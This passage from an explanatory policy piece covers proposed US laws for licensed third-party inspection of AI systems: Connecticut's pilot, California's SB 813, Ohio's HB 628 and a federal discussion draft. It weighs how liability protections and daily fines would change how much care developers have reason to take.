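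In June, Connecticut passed a law allowing the state to license up to five private organisations to check AI systems, in a voluntary pilot that starts in July 2027. If a system passed, courts would give that some weight. California's SB 813 would go further and protect certified systems from some liability. Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in early August, would have courts presume that a verified developer is not liable for the kinds of harm the inspectors had checked for. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as hiding a risk or deliberate misconduct.

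Unlike the proposals above, these bills could make investors and insurers bear less of the loss. If Ohio's presumption halved the chance that a court would hold the example company liable, preventing event B would be worth $1bn a year to its shareholders instead of $2bn. The inspections would have to prevent enough harm to make up for this weaker incentive. Weil doubts that they would if developers chose and paid their own inspectors, as bond issuers did with rating agencies before 2008. CSIS, whose sponsor designed the scheme, replies that inspectors would need a licence and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check.

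In June, two members of Congress released the most ambitious federal text, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft. It would make large frontier developers hire a licensed inspector within a year and submit to a review every six months, with fines of up to $1m a day for each violation. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365m, close to the $400m a year that preventing event C is worth to the example company's shareholders. For that event, a fine could therefore give shareholders nearly as much reason for care as the threat of losing the whole company.
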